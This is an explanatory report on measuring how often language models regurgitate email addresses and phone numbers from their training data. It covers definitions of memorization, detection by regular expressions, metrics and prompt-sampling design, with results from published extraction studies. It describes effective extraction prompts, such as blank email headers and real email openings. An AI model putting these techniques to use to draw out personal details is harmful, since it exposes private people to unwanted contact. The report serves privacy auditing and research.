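# Measuring how often language models repeat personal information from their training data

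## Background: how a model comes to repeat personal information

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns from a very large body of text, its training data. Developers take most of that text from the web, where email addresses, phone numbers and other personal information (data that relates to an identifiable person) are common. A model sometimes repeats these details in its output. Researchers estimate how often this happens by giving the model many short snippets of web text, searching its output for strings formatted like email addresses or phone numbers, and checking whether each match appears in the training data.

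*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) includes some of the outputs obtained this way. Given the snippet "More Girls' Fencing Dec 11", the model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, continued with the year, then an email address at enron.com, then an invented history of a women's national team. The snippet contained no request for an address and had no connection to the energy company Enron, but the researchers had put the address in the model's training text.

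Models also repeat text that nobody planted in their training data. Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) answer the question in their title, *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, with "Most likely not", but they also show the original GPT-2 continuing a short web snippet with the correct work address, email, phone and fax number of a man they call Peter W. A web search found his details on only six pages.

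### From training text to output

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example "This is preposterous!", which might become six tokens: this, is, prepo, ster, ous and the exclamation mark. A model's vocabulary usually holds between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

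The prompt is the text a person supplies, and the continuation is the text the model adds. To generate a continuation, the software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It can pick tokens in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same continuation. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can give different continuations.

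The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to raise this product for the training text. In practice, it minimizes the negative logarithm of the product, which is equivalent. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the best possible solution to this objective, taken literally, is to memorize which token follows every stretch of training text.

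Real models stay far from that solution. GPT-2 went through its 40 gigabytes of training text about 12 times, and its loss (the quantity that training minimizes) was only about 10% lower on that text than on text it had not seen. A model with a gap this small can still memorize individual documents, though many people took small gaps as a sign that large models do not. The gap is an average over millions of documents, so a few strings that the model predicts almost perfectly may barely change it.

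An email address might be ten tokens long. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 1%, the whole address has a probability of 1 in 10^20, and no realistic number of attempts will produce it. If training has raised each probability to 90%, then from the right starting point, sampling from the model's full distribution produces the address about one time in three, and greedy decoding produces it every time.

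Much of language follows rules that a model can reuse, but a phone number mostly does not, so training raises the number's probability mostly by making the model memorize it. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) uses information theory to separate what a model can derive from reusable rules from the facts that no rule determines, which it has to store one by one. The last six digits of someone's phone number are such a fact. An email address is a mixed case, because anyone who has seen a company's other addresses can often guess the next one from the employee's name.

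Language models are much more likely to memorize strings that are repeated in their training data, and Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorize more than smaller ones. Models can also memorize rare strings. According to Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020), many of the personal details extracted from GPT-2 appeared in only one training document. GPT-2 could still have been trained on such a detail many times, because a page may repeat an address several times and training made about 12 passes over every page.

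### Memorization, extraction and discovery

In this report, a model has memorized a string from its training data if it gives that string a much higher probability than it would have without seeing it in training. A model regurgitates a string when it writes out that string from its training data, whether or not the person prompting it intended this. A model can memorize a string without ever regurgitating it.

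Researchers can only test for memorization with particular prompts, and the choice of prompts leads to two concepts of memorization. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) define both in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They write $\mathbb{X}$ for the training set and $\text{Gen}(p)$ for the model's output on a prompt $p$.

- **Extractable memorization:** a training example $x$ counts as extractably memorized if someone who cannot see $\mathbb{X}$ is able to come up with a prompt $p$ for which $\text{Gen}(p)=x$.
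- **Discoverable memorization:** for a training example $[p\,\|\,x]$, meaning a prefix $p$ with $x$ directly after it, $x$ is discoverably memorized if $\text{Gen}(p)=x$.

Suppose a training page contains the line "For press enquiries call Jane Doe on" followed by a phone number. To test for discoverable memorization, a researcher prompts the model with those exact words and checks whether it produces the number. Only someone who has the training data can run this test. To test for extractable memorization, the researcher has to get the number with a different prompt, such as a random snippet from an unrelated web page. This is closer to what a curious or malicious outsider could do, and to what might happen to an ordinary user by accident.

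Under the definition of extractable memorization, a string counts as memorized if at least one prompt makes the model produce it. One success is therefore enough to show that a string is extractable, but even 25,000 failures don't rule it out. The definition also has a loophole, which Carlini and colleagues noticed in their own earlier version of it. If a prompt contains a sentence and tells the model to repeat it, the model will usually do so, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Carlini and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping their prompts short.

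### Patterns, hits and misses

Researchers find addresses in millions of tokens of output by using a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. A simple one for email addresses is `[a-z.]+@[a-z]+\.com`. The square brackets list the permitted characters, the plus sign means "one or more of these", and `\.` stands for an actual dot. The pattern therefore matches one or more lower-case letters or dots, an at sign, one or more lower-case letters, and ".com".

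The search pattern for email addresses matches jane.doe@example.com and your.name@company.com, a placeholder of the sort used in web forms, but misses jane_doe7@example.org. Every hit is a format match, which means the string has the form of an email address but may be real or invented.

Precision and recall describe how well such a detector works. Say a batch of outputs contains 50 people's addresses, and the pattern returns 40 matches, of which 36 are correct. Precision is the share of matches that are correct, here 36 of 40, or 90%. Recall is the share of the addresses that the detector finds, here 36 of 50, or 72%. The four wrong matches are false positives. Any of the 14 missed addresses that came from the training data are false negatives for the measurement as a whole, because they are regurgitated personal information that is left out of the count.

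### The procedure in outline

The study by Borkar and colleagues is a good example because they controlled the training text and so knew every address in it. They studied how adding or removing some people's addresses changes what a model reveals about others, but their basic measuring procedure is standard.

1. **Prepare the training text.** The authors took WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of the company's internal mail. Each address occurs exactly once. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the version with 1.5 billion parameters, on the result; fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new text. They also ran experiments with Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2B.
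2. **Draw the prompts.** For each experiment they sampled 25,000 different ten-token sequences uniformly at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.
3. **Generate.** The model wrote 256 tokens for each prompt, 6.4 million in all, with greedy decoding or with top-k sampling at k = 40.
4. **Detect.** A regular expression picked out the email addresses in all 25,000 outputs.
5. **Verify.** An address counted as extracted if it also stood in the training set. It could appear anywhere in the output, with any text around it.

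Before fine-tuning, the researchers ran the same prompts through the unmodified models to make sure the models did not already produce the addresses. The final number counts verified values, which are format matches that the researchers found in the training data. The largest count they report for a whole model in their main experiment on adding addresses is 283.

The authors acknowledge that the method can miss addresses, but say this would only make regurgitation look rarer than it is. For some results, they also test discoverable memorization, using the exact text that came before an address in training.

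Two features of the set-up affect how well its numbers apply to other models. Each address appears exactly once in the training text, but some of the models were trained on that text, and therefore on each address, three times. The addresses were also inserted into the middle of unrelated encyclopedia passages. On a real contact page, a name and a job title come before the address and help to predict it. The inserted addresses lack that context, which is probably why so many of the printed examples interrupt a sentence about baseball or hospitals.

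The method is based on work by Carlini and colleagues, who generated text from GPT-2 in three ways. In one, they prompted the model with five to ten tokens of Common Crawl text and sampled 256 tokens with k = 40. OpenAI had not released the training data, so the researchers had to check for memorization by hand. From 600,000 outputs, they picked 1,800 that were suspiciously easy for the model to predict, searched Google for matching passages, and then had OpenAI check the samples against the original data. They confirmed 604 memorized examples, of which 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals.

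That is a precision of 33.5%. The recall is unknown because nobody read the other 598,000 or so outputs. Nasr and colleagues made it practical to check every output by working with models whose training data is public and replacing the web searches with an automatic lookup.

### Repeating, inventing and looking up

Between August and October 2026, a Spanish engineer named Fernando received at least eight messages and calls meant for businesses. One woman wanted a refund from an online pharmacy, and someone else was looking for a used mountain bike. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that most of the mistakes Fernando could trace came from Google's Gemini Flash, which had given out his number as the business's contact, and one came from ChatGPT.

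This may be regurgitation, since Fernando's number could have appeared in the training text of both models. But the calls could also have other explanations.

The models may have invented the number. A model that has seen many Spanish phone numbers can produce a new one in the right format, and so many numbers are in use that an invented one will often belong to someone. Fernando came to doubt this explanation because the mistake kept happening. The repetition is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because models could repeatedly produce his number without ever having seen it if its digits follow an easily predicted pattern.

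The chatbot may instead have looked the number up. Many chat products can search the web and add the text of the pages they find to the prompt, where the model can copy from it. A number found this way need not have been in the training data, and deleting it from there would not stop the calls. Solipsys' *AI Doxxing* describes a similar case, in which Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, gave out a private person's number. It lists hallucination (the usual word for a model's inventions) and poisoned data as possible causes. An outsider who sees only the answer has little evidence of where the number came from.

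The procedure used by Borkar and colleagues deals with most of this by design. Their models ran without web search, so they could not look anything up. Their sample outputs mix addresses from the training data with others that appear nowhere in it, and the check against the training set removes these invented ones.

Running the prompts through the original models does not rule out lucky guesses, because those models had not yet had the fine-tuning that teaches how Enron built its addresses. A model that has learned the pattern from a few hundred examples can combine a common first name and a common surname in the same way, and sometimes the result will be an address that was in the training text. That address then counts as extracted, even if the model would have written it without ever seeing it. A non-member control, which is a comparison with similar text known not to have been in the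 training data, would help. Here, the researchers would count how many genuine Enron addresses the model writes that they had left out of the fine-tuning data.

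## Choosing the quantity to report

At the end of a run, a researcher has thousands of outputs and a record of the verified values in each. There are several ways to calculate how often the model repeats personal information, and they can give very different numbers.

In an invented example, a model's training data contains 10,000 different email addresses. Researchers prompt the model with 25,000 random snippets of web text and generate one 256-token continuation for each. They find one verified address in each of 60 outputs. Some addresses come up more than once, so the 60 outputs contain only 40 different addresses.

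The researchers could accurately report that 0.24% of outputs contained an address from the training data, that the model repeated 40 addresses, or that it repeated 0.4% of the addresses it was trained on.

### Four quantities

Let $N$ be the number of outputs, $V_i$ the set of verified values in output $i$, and $A$ the set of different values in the training data. The share of outputs that contain at least one verified value is

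$$\frac{|\{i : V_i \neq \varnothing\}|}{N}=\frac{60}{25{,}000}=0.24\%.$$

This is the quantity to use for ordinary exposure, meaning how often a user of the model will come across another person's details. It is realistic only to the extent that its prompts resemble what people type. Few people ask a chatbot to continue ten random tokens from a web page, so the 0.24% applies to continuations of web text and may be far off for other uses.

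The number of distinct verified values is

$$\Big|\bigcup_{i=1}^{N} V_i\Big|=40.$$

The number of distinct addresses in the outputs measures total exposure, or how many addresses the whole run revealed. It can be much smaller than the number of outputs with a match. When Carlini and colleagues generated 200,000 outputs from GPT-2 without any web text as a prompt, several hundred of them were copies of the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a streaming site. Counting distinct texts treats these copies as one case of memorization rather than several hundred.

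The total number of outputs containing personal information and the number of distinct values don't show how often each value appeared. If 60 outputs each contain one of 40 addresses, one address could appear 21 times and the other 39 once each, or 20 could appear twice and 20 once. Publishing the count for each value is therefore useful, and researchers can do this without printing the values.

Dividing the distinct count by the number of values in the training data gives the share recovered:

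$$\frac{\big|\bigcup_{i} V_i\big|}{|A|}=\frac{40}{10{,}000}=0.4\%.$$

This ratio is the average risk to the addresses in the data for a run of this size. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) use the same ratio to score an attacker in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*. They call it recall, but it covers the whole attack, whereas the recall of a regular expression concerns only the text it searches.

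Calculating the share recovered requires a complete list of the personal information in the training data, which is hard to get for a large dataset. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) estimate in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* that the Pile, a public training set of 383 billion tokens, contains about 12.6 million email addresses. Their software found 16.4 million matches, and they reduced this number after checking a sample by hand. But the estimate counts an address that appears on fifty pages fifty times, so dividing 40 distinct addresses by it would not give the share of addresses recovered.

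Occurrences are the right unit for the last quantity, the completion rate, which applies the test for discoverable memorization to $M$ known instances of personal information. If $p_j$ is the text directly before instance $x_j$ in training, the rate is

$$\frac{|\{j : \text{Gen}(p_j)=x_j\}|}{M}.$$

The invented run cannot be used to calculate a completion rate, because its prompts did not come from the training data. A completion rate is a good measure of the risk to people in the data when someone already has the surrounding text. It can be much higher than the share recovered with random prompts. For example, Subramani and colleagues got 13.6% on 483 instances with the largest model they tested.

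All four quantities count only verified values. Counting every string in the right format instead can give a much larger number. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, gave GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model trained on the Pile, 5,000 prompts per run, such as the start of a request to send an email. An average run produced 1,632 different strings in the format of an email address, of which 27 were in the researchers' list of Enron addresses from the training data. Some of the others may be real addresses from elsewhere in the Pile, so 27 is a minimum, but 1,632 would be a very poor estimate of how many addresses the model had repeated.

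### The risk to one person

When the share recovered is 0.4%, the average chance of recovering an address is 1 in 250, but each person's actual chance could be higher or lower than that.

Makhlouf and colleagues ran seven models with three kinds of prompt and recovered 1,843 of the 86,689 Enron addresses on their list, or 2.1%. The rate varied widely with how often an address occurred in the training data. They recovered three of the 1,806 addresses that occurred only once and 1,191 (27%) of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. The overall rate therefore greatly understates the risk to somebody whose address was in a signature that colleagues kept quoting in their replies, and greatly overstates it for most people on the list.

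The same problem comes up in copyright research. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) warns that average extraction rates can hide how a model has memorized particular works. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's software for privacy audits, classifies extraction rates as average-case measures and uses a different measure for the worst case.

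For a single address, the relevant quantity is the probability that it appears in an output. Lukas and colleagues call this its extractability and estimate it as the fraction of outputs that contain the address. In the invented run, the estimate is 1 in 25,000 for an address that appears once and zero for one that never appears, though the real probability for the latter may just be too small to detect in a run of this size.

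Small probabilities matter when there are many outputs. If an address has probability $p$ of appearing in one output, its chance of appearing at least once in $n$ independent outputs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula for repeated attempts with a string's own prefix, but the formula also works for prompts drawn independently at random. An address with a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in any one output has a 22% chance of appearing at least once in 25,000 outputs, and is almost certain to appear in a million.

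### Rates and counts in open models

Nasr and colleagues reported both a rate and a distinct count for nine open base models, which are trained to continue text but not further trained as chat assistants. They prompted each model with random five-token sequences from 100 million bytes of Wikipedia and generated one billion tokens per model. They counted a passage as memorized if at least 50 tokens in a row exactly matched the training data, and they filtered out repetitive matches such as blank space and lists of numbers.

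| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share of generated tokens memorized | Distinct 50-token strings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 | 0.236% | 444,948 |
| GPT-J | 6 | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Pythia | 1.4 | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia, deduplicated data | 1.4 | 0.578% | 837,582 |
| Pythia | 6.9 | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| Pythia, deduplicated data | 6.9 | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |
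| RedPajama-INCITE | 3 | 0.772% | 1,596,928 |
| RedPajama-INCITE | 7 | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |

They gave both the rate and the number of distinct strings because the rate is hard to interpret by itself. A model that wrote the same memorized passage thousands of times would have a high rate while revealing almost nothing. In a milder case from the table, GPT-J has a slightly lower rate than the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo but produced a third more distinct strings, so which model leaks more depends on the measure used.

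These numbers cover all kinds of text, including software licences and news, so they are not rates of personal information. The rate is also a share of tokens, which makes it look small next to a share of outputs. In the invented example, the 60 addresses appear in 0.24% of outputs. If each address is ten tokens long, the same addresses take up 600 of the 6.4 million generated tokens, or about 0.009%.

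The distinct strings overlap, so their number is not the number of separate passages. A copied passage of 60 tokens, for example, contains 11 strings of 50 tokens, one starting at each of its first 11 tokens. For the smallest GPT-Neo, the 365,479 distinct strings would fill more than 18 million tokens if none overlapped, but only 1.6 million of its tokens were memorized.

### Why a 50-token rule does not work for email addresses

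Nasr and colleagues chose a match length of 50 tokens to rule out coincidence. They compared the training data with news articles written after it was collected and found no shared passage longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. They doubled that length to be safe.

An email address is much too short to pass this test on its own, so it would count only if the model also copied 40 or so tokens around it. In the fencing example from Borkar and colleagues, the address came from the training data but the text around it did not, so a 50-token rule would not count it.

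Lowering the threshold to ten tokens would cause the opposite problem, because short pieces of text often match by chance. Nasr and colleagues print an output containing the words "I mean, it was dark, but", which also appear in their reference data. They doubt that the phrase's presence in that data is why the model wrote it.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did for 7.5% of passages from the model's training data and for about 1.8% of comparable passages outside that data. So about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary prediction.

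That fraction does not apply to email addresses, which can be easier or harder to guess than ten tokens of encyclopedia prose. Researchers therefore drop the length rule for personal information and require the complete address to match one in the training data.

Researchers still have to decide what a match means. Makhlouf and colleagues accept that a model may have built a verified email address from a pattern such as first name, dot, last name, but they count it anyway because it exposes a real person's contact details. Cooper and colleagues would call an address memorized only if the model gave it a higher probability than comparable addresses from outside the training data. Both positions are reasonable, but the first concerns exposure and the second concerns memorization. How the model arrived at an address makes no difference to someone who receives unwanted email, but it matters to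 a developer deciding whether to remove addresses from the training data, because removal would not stop the model from guessing them.

### Settings to report with every figure

Each of these quantities depends on the prompts, the decoding method, and the number and length of the outputs, as well as on the model.

The choice of prompts can have a large effect on the result. Using GPT-J and the same number of prompts each time, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered an average of 374 addresses per run with an email header whose fields were all blank, 114 with sentences written to ask for contact details, and 413 with the opening words of real training emails.

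Whether a string is counted can depend on the decoding method. Hayes and colleagues prompted Pythia 12B with the first 50 tokens of a training passage. Greedy decoding got the next 36 tokens right, then chose a wrong token because the correct one was only the second most probable, and it never returned to the passage. Top-k sampling with k = 40 produced the whole 50-token continuation with a probability of 16.2% per attempt, which by the formula above gives an 83% chance of producing it at least once in ten attempts. A completion rate based on greedy decoding counts this passage as not reproduced.

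Longer outputs give the model more chances to write an address. The invented run has one verified address for every 107,000 tokens. If that density stayed the same, doubling the output length from 256 to 512 tokens would raise the share of outputs with an address from 0.24% to nearly 0.48%, with no change in the model.

The number of outputs affects some of the quantities more than others. With 50,000 prompts of the same kind, the share of outputs would probably stay close to 0.24%, and only become more precise. The distinct count would grow. If $p_v$ is the probability that address $v$ appears in one output, the expected number of distinct addresses is

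$$\sum_{v\in A}\big[1-(1-p_v)^N\big],$$

which rises with $N$ but more and more slowly, as the likely addresses run out. Twice as many prompts would therefore be expected to yield more than 40 addresses but fewer than 80. Nasr and colleagues saw the same slowdown on a much larger scale: when they generated 500 times as much text with GPT-J, they found over 30 million distinct strings, about 50 times as many as before.

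As sampling continues, the rate of new strings falls faster for some models than for others, so a longer run can reverse a ranking. In the table, Pythia 1.4B is ahead of GPT-J on distinct strings, but GPT-J overtook it with enough further sampling. Statistical methods can estimate what a longer run would find, but they also require a known starting number of outputs.

More sampling can also lower precision. Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and searched its output for names and other personal details. In 500,000 tokens of output, half of the details they found were in the training data. In four million tokens, they recovered a larger share of the training data's personal information (23%), but only 30% of the details they found were in the training data.

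For these reasons, Cooper and colleagues want extractable memorization to include only strings that the model is nearly certain to produce within a realistic number of attempts. In their tests on books, a probability as low as 1 in 10^27 could be enough to show that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a 50-token passage, but nobody could ever sample enough text to see the model produce it.

A full report of the invented result might therefore read: "We drew 25,000 ten-token prompts at random from Common Crawl and generated one 256-token continuation for each, using top-k sampling with k = 40. Of these outputs, 60 (0.24%) contained a verified email address. Together they contained 40 distinct addresses, or 0.4% of the 10,000 in the training data."

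## Drawing the prompts

The share of outputs that contain a verified value is an average over whatever prompts the researchers used. To get random web prompts, researchers typically:

1. Choose a source of text, such as a sample of Common Crawl, and strip out the HTML and scripts.
2. Split the text into documents, so that no prompt runs from the end of one page into the start of the next.
3. Draw a starting position uniformly at random from all those that leave room for a full prompt.
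4. Take a fixed number of tokens from that position, usually five or ten.
5. Discard duplicates.
6. Discard prompts that contain an email address, a phone number or part of one.
7. Save the list, and use the same list for every model in a comparison.

### The source of the text

Common Crawl includes shops, forums, company sites and personal pages, so snippets from it prompt a model to produce many kinds of text. Wikipedia is cleaner and easier to handle, and Nasr and colleagues took all their prompts for open models from it. But encyclopedia articles rarely give anyone's phone number, and a model prompted with part of an article will mostly produce more encyclopedic text.

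Many models have Common Crawl and Wikipedia text in their training data, so a random snippet from either is sometimes the beginning of a training passage. Carlini and colleagues tried to limit this by prompting GPT-2, whose training pages came from links posted on Reddit, with text from Common Crawl. They argued that any remaining overlap was rare and only a few tokens long.

It is hard to avoid all overlap between prompts and training data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) took 2,000 everyday English sentences from Tatoeba, a volunteer-written collection, and searched the tested models' training data for each one. They had to drop 358 sentences for one training set and 826 for the much larger Dolma 3, which was used to train OLMo 3 32B.

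Whether to drop prompts that overlap the training data depends on what is being measured. Studies of extractable memorization can keep them, because the definition allows for someone who draws snippets from the web and sometimes hits training text by chance. Researchers have to remove them if they want to know what a model reproduces when its prompt contains no training text. With ten-token snippets, that would remove many ordinary phrases and leave the unusual ones, so it may be better to flag the overlapping prompts and report the rate with and without them.

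### Length and weighting

A prompt of five or ten tokens can suggest a subject but contains little that the model could copy. A 50-token snippet that happened to be in the training data would make the run partly a test of discoverable memorization.

The same number of tokens can hold very different amounts of text. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, used the first twelve words of Enron emails as prompts, which averaged 88 tokens because email headers are full of addresses. Models also split text into tokens differently, so researchers should save the prompts as text and give every model the same words.

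Drawing positions uniformly favors long documents. If document $d$ has $L_d$ tokens and the prompt has $m$, the document offers $L_d-m+1$ starting positions, and its chance of supplying a given prompt is

$$\frac{L_d-m+1}{\sum_j (L_j-m+1)}.$$

Researchers can draw prompts by picking random token positions from the whole collection, or by picking a random document and then a position inside it, which gives every document the same chance. Suppose a collection has 900 documents of 200 tokens and 100 documents of 10,000 tokens. The first method takes about 15% of the prompts from the short documents, while the second takes 90% from them. Contact pages tend to be short, so the second method probably finds more addresses in the same model. The phrase "uniformly at random from Common Crawl" could describe either method, so researchers should state which one they used.

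### Duplicates and prompts with personal information

Menus and cookie notices recur across the web, so prompts drawn from web text can repeat. A repeated prompt adds nothing under greedy decoding, which produces the same output each time, but it gives a new output under top-k sampling. Removing duplicates slightly reduces the weight of common boilerplate. Borkar and colleagues used 25,000 different prompts, whereas Nasr and colleagues drew hundreds of millions with replacement. For short random snippets, removing duplicates probably makes little difference.

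Personal information in the prompts matters much more, because a model can copy it. Khaderi and colleagues tested three models trained on the Pile in ten-turn conversations. In their main experiment, each conversation opened with the start of a real email, which contained 3.9 known Enron addresses on average. Between 29% and 53% of the matches, depending on the model, were already in the model's input when it wrote them. Without a check for this, these matches would all have looked like memorization.

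Near-copies of the answer in a prompt are harder to spot than exact copies. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, prompted multilingual models with the 100 tokens that came before a known phone number or email address in the training data. They read through the phone numbers that the models got right and found that many of the prompts already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed only in the last digit or two.

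A random cut can also leave part of an address in the prompt, which a regular expression for whole addresses will miss. Researchers can avoid this by searching the source pages before cutting them and discarding any snippet that overlaps a match.

Khaderi and colleagues kept their prompts but did not count any value already in the model's input. This has the advantage of leaving the sample unchanged. Step 6 disproportionately discards prompts from pages full of contact details, which probably lowers the rate a little.

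### How many prompts, and when to reuse them

The rarer the outputs of interest, the more prompts are needed. In the earlier invented example, 0.24% of outputs contained an address. At that rate, 25,000 prompts would give about 60 outputs with an address, while 1,000 would give two or three, with a 9% chance of giving none.

Using the same list of prompts for every model makes comparisons fairer. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on increasing numbers of email addresses and tested them all with the same prompts, so no model could do better just because it got easier prompts.

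A fixed list of prompts can miss personal information that other prompts would extract. In another experiment, the same researchers removed every extracted address from the training data, retrained the model and ran the same prompts again. This extracted new addresses at first, but none after four rounds. The researchers note that other prompts or another sampling method could still have extracted more, so a second list, kept aside until the end, is a useful check.

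### What random web prompts estimate

Let $Q(p)$ be the probability of drawing prompt $p$, and $h(p)$ the probability that the model's output for $p$ contains a verified value. The share of outputs with a verified value is an estimate of

$$\theta=\sum_p Q(p)\,h(p).$$

The researcher chooses $Q$, so even though $h$ is fixed for a given model, $\theta$ differs between prompts drawn from Common Crawl, from Wikipedia and from questions typed into a chat window. With random web prompts, the researcher estimates how often the model writes someone's personal details when it continues an average piece of web text.

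Random snippets of web text rarely come right before an email address. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains about one email address per 30,000 tokens. If Common Crawl had the same density, 25,000 random snippets would include, on average, less than one that ended right before an email address. The 256 tokens of original text after each snippet would together contain about 210 addresses, many of them on the same few pages.

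*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) estimates that C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, contains 19.7 million phone numbers and 7.6 million email addresses. Even so, nearly all random prompts start the model on text where contact details would be out of place, and most of the computing goes into outputs that contain none.

### Sampling more from pages with contact details

Prompts can be drawn by stratified sampling, which survey researchers often use to study a rare group. They sample a larger share of that group than of the rest of the population, then give its members less weight in the result.

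In this case, the researcher divides all the positions in the source text into groups before generating anything. One group could contain the positions shortly before an email address or phone number, and the other everything else. If group $s$ makes up a share $W_s$ of all positions, and $k_s$ of its $n_s$ prompts lead to an output with a verified value, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\sum_s W_s\,\frac{k_s}{n_s}.$$

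To continue the invented example, suppose 4% of positions are close to contact details. Prompts from these positions lead to a verified address 3.6% of the time, and all other prompts 0.1% of the time. The table shows the expected results of two ways of dividing 25,000 prompts.

| Group | Share of positions | Prompts, uniform draw | Outputs with an address | Prompts, stratified draw | Outputs with an address |
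|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Near contact details | 4% | 1,000 | 36 | 10,000 | 360 |
| Everything else | 96% | 24,000 | 24 | 15,000 | 15 |
| Total | 100% | 25,000 | 60 | 25,000 | 375 |

The stratified draw finds more than six times as many outputs with an address. Dividing 375 by 25,000 would give 1.5%, which is far too high for average web text, but weighting the groups gives the right answer:

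$$0.04\times\frac{360}{10{,}000}+0.96\times\frac{15}{15{,}000}=0.144\%+0.096\%=0.24\%.$$

Despite the extra matches, the standard error of the rate (the typical size of its random error) falls only from 0.031 to 0.026 percentage points, because the estimate for the large group now rests on just 15 outputs. Moving another 10,000 prompts to the contact group would raise the expected number of outputs with an address to 725, but would also raise the standard error to 0.043 points, higher than with a uniform draw. In this example, putting about 5,000 prompts in the contact group gives the most accurate estimate of the rate.

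A stratified draw is most useful for collecting many examples, such as to check how well a regular expression works. The weights correct the share of outputs but not the number of distinct addresses, which will usually be higher than in a uniform run of the same size, and the two counts are not comparable.

### Blank headers, targeted sentences and real emails

Researchers can also write prompts meant to make a model produce contact details. Makhlouf and colleagues compared three kinds of these prompts on seven models trained on the Pile: four Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, GPT-Neo 125M and 1.3B, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion.

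- The blank headers were four email headers in which fields such as "From:", "To:" and "Subject:" were all empty.
- The targeted sentences were 813 prompts from an earlier study, such as one that ends "please send an email to".
- The real training text was the first twelve words of an Enron email that contained a known address or phone number.

Each run used one model and 5,000 prompts of one kind, with top-k sampling at k = 40 and up to 256 new tokens per prompt. The researchers ran each combination of model and prompt type with three random seeds, for a total of 63 runs and 315,000 outputs. They checked the email matches against their list of Enron addresses and the phone matches against 27,262 numbers from the Enron emails. The table gives the average number of distinct verified values per run for the four largest models.

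| Model | Emails, blank header | Emails, targeted sentence | Emails, real text | Phones, blank header | Phones, targeted sentence | Phones, real text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia 410M | 88 | 3 | 75 | 45 | 7 | 35 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 172 | 27 | 163 | 58 | 15 | 58 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 263 | 18 | 184 | 90 | 22 | 74 |
| GPT-J 6B | 374 | 114 | 413 | 76 | 59 | 180 |

For email addresses, a blank header works about as well as real training text. The difference between GPT-J's counts, 374 and 413, is within the variation between seeds, and Pythia 1.4B repeated more addresses with the blank header. For phone numbers, real text was more than twice as effective as a blank header with GPT-J, but it had no such advantage with the other three models.

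Makhlouf and colleagues suggest that blank headers work because they look like the start of the emails in the training data. This would also help explain why the order differs between emails and phone numbers. An email address belongs directly after "From:" or "To:", so the model can fill one in almost at once. A phone number is more likely to be in the signature, so a model given a blank header first has to make up a sender and a message. The opening of a real email often identifies the sender, and a model that has memorized that person's signature can then reproduce it. GPT-J may have memorized more signatures than the smaller models.

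The researchers' choice of real emails may also have contributed, since some were in the pool because they contained a phone number. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

Some of the 413 addresses may be copied from the prompt. Real email openings contain addresses, and the model can repeat them in its continuation, so searching only the continuation does not exclude copies. Khaderi and colleagues studied conversations that opened with the same kind of text, and copies made up 53% of GPT-J's matches. A blank header contains nothing to copy, so it may be better than a real opening at revealing memorized addresses. The phone numbers are less likely to be copies, because all the known values in Khaderi and colleagues' openings were email addresses.

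The targeted sentences did badly partly because the researchers counted an email address only if it was on the Enron list. A request to email a support team resembles a company's help page, and if the model then repeats a real support address from elsewhere in the Pile, it doesn't count. Mentioning Enron seems to help a lot. Khaderi and colleagues gave Pythia 12B ten prompts in a row without letting it see the earlier ones. It revealed 1.9 values on average, about 1.3 of them in the last three turns, and two of those turns used prompts that named Enron.

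Those runs used only four blank headers, so nearly all the variety in their outputs came from random sampling. With greedy decoding, the 5,000 prompts would have produced at most four different outputs per model.

### Empty prompts and true prefixes

The simplest prompt is just the marker that opens a document. Carlini and colleagues checked 600 promising GPT-2 outputs generated from this marker and confirmed 191 as memorized, compared with 273 of 600 when they started from web snippets. Without a snippet, the model repeatedly produces the same likely openings. The memorized text they found this way in their first attempt had probably appeared many times in the training data.

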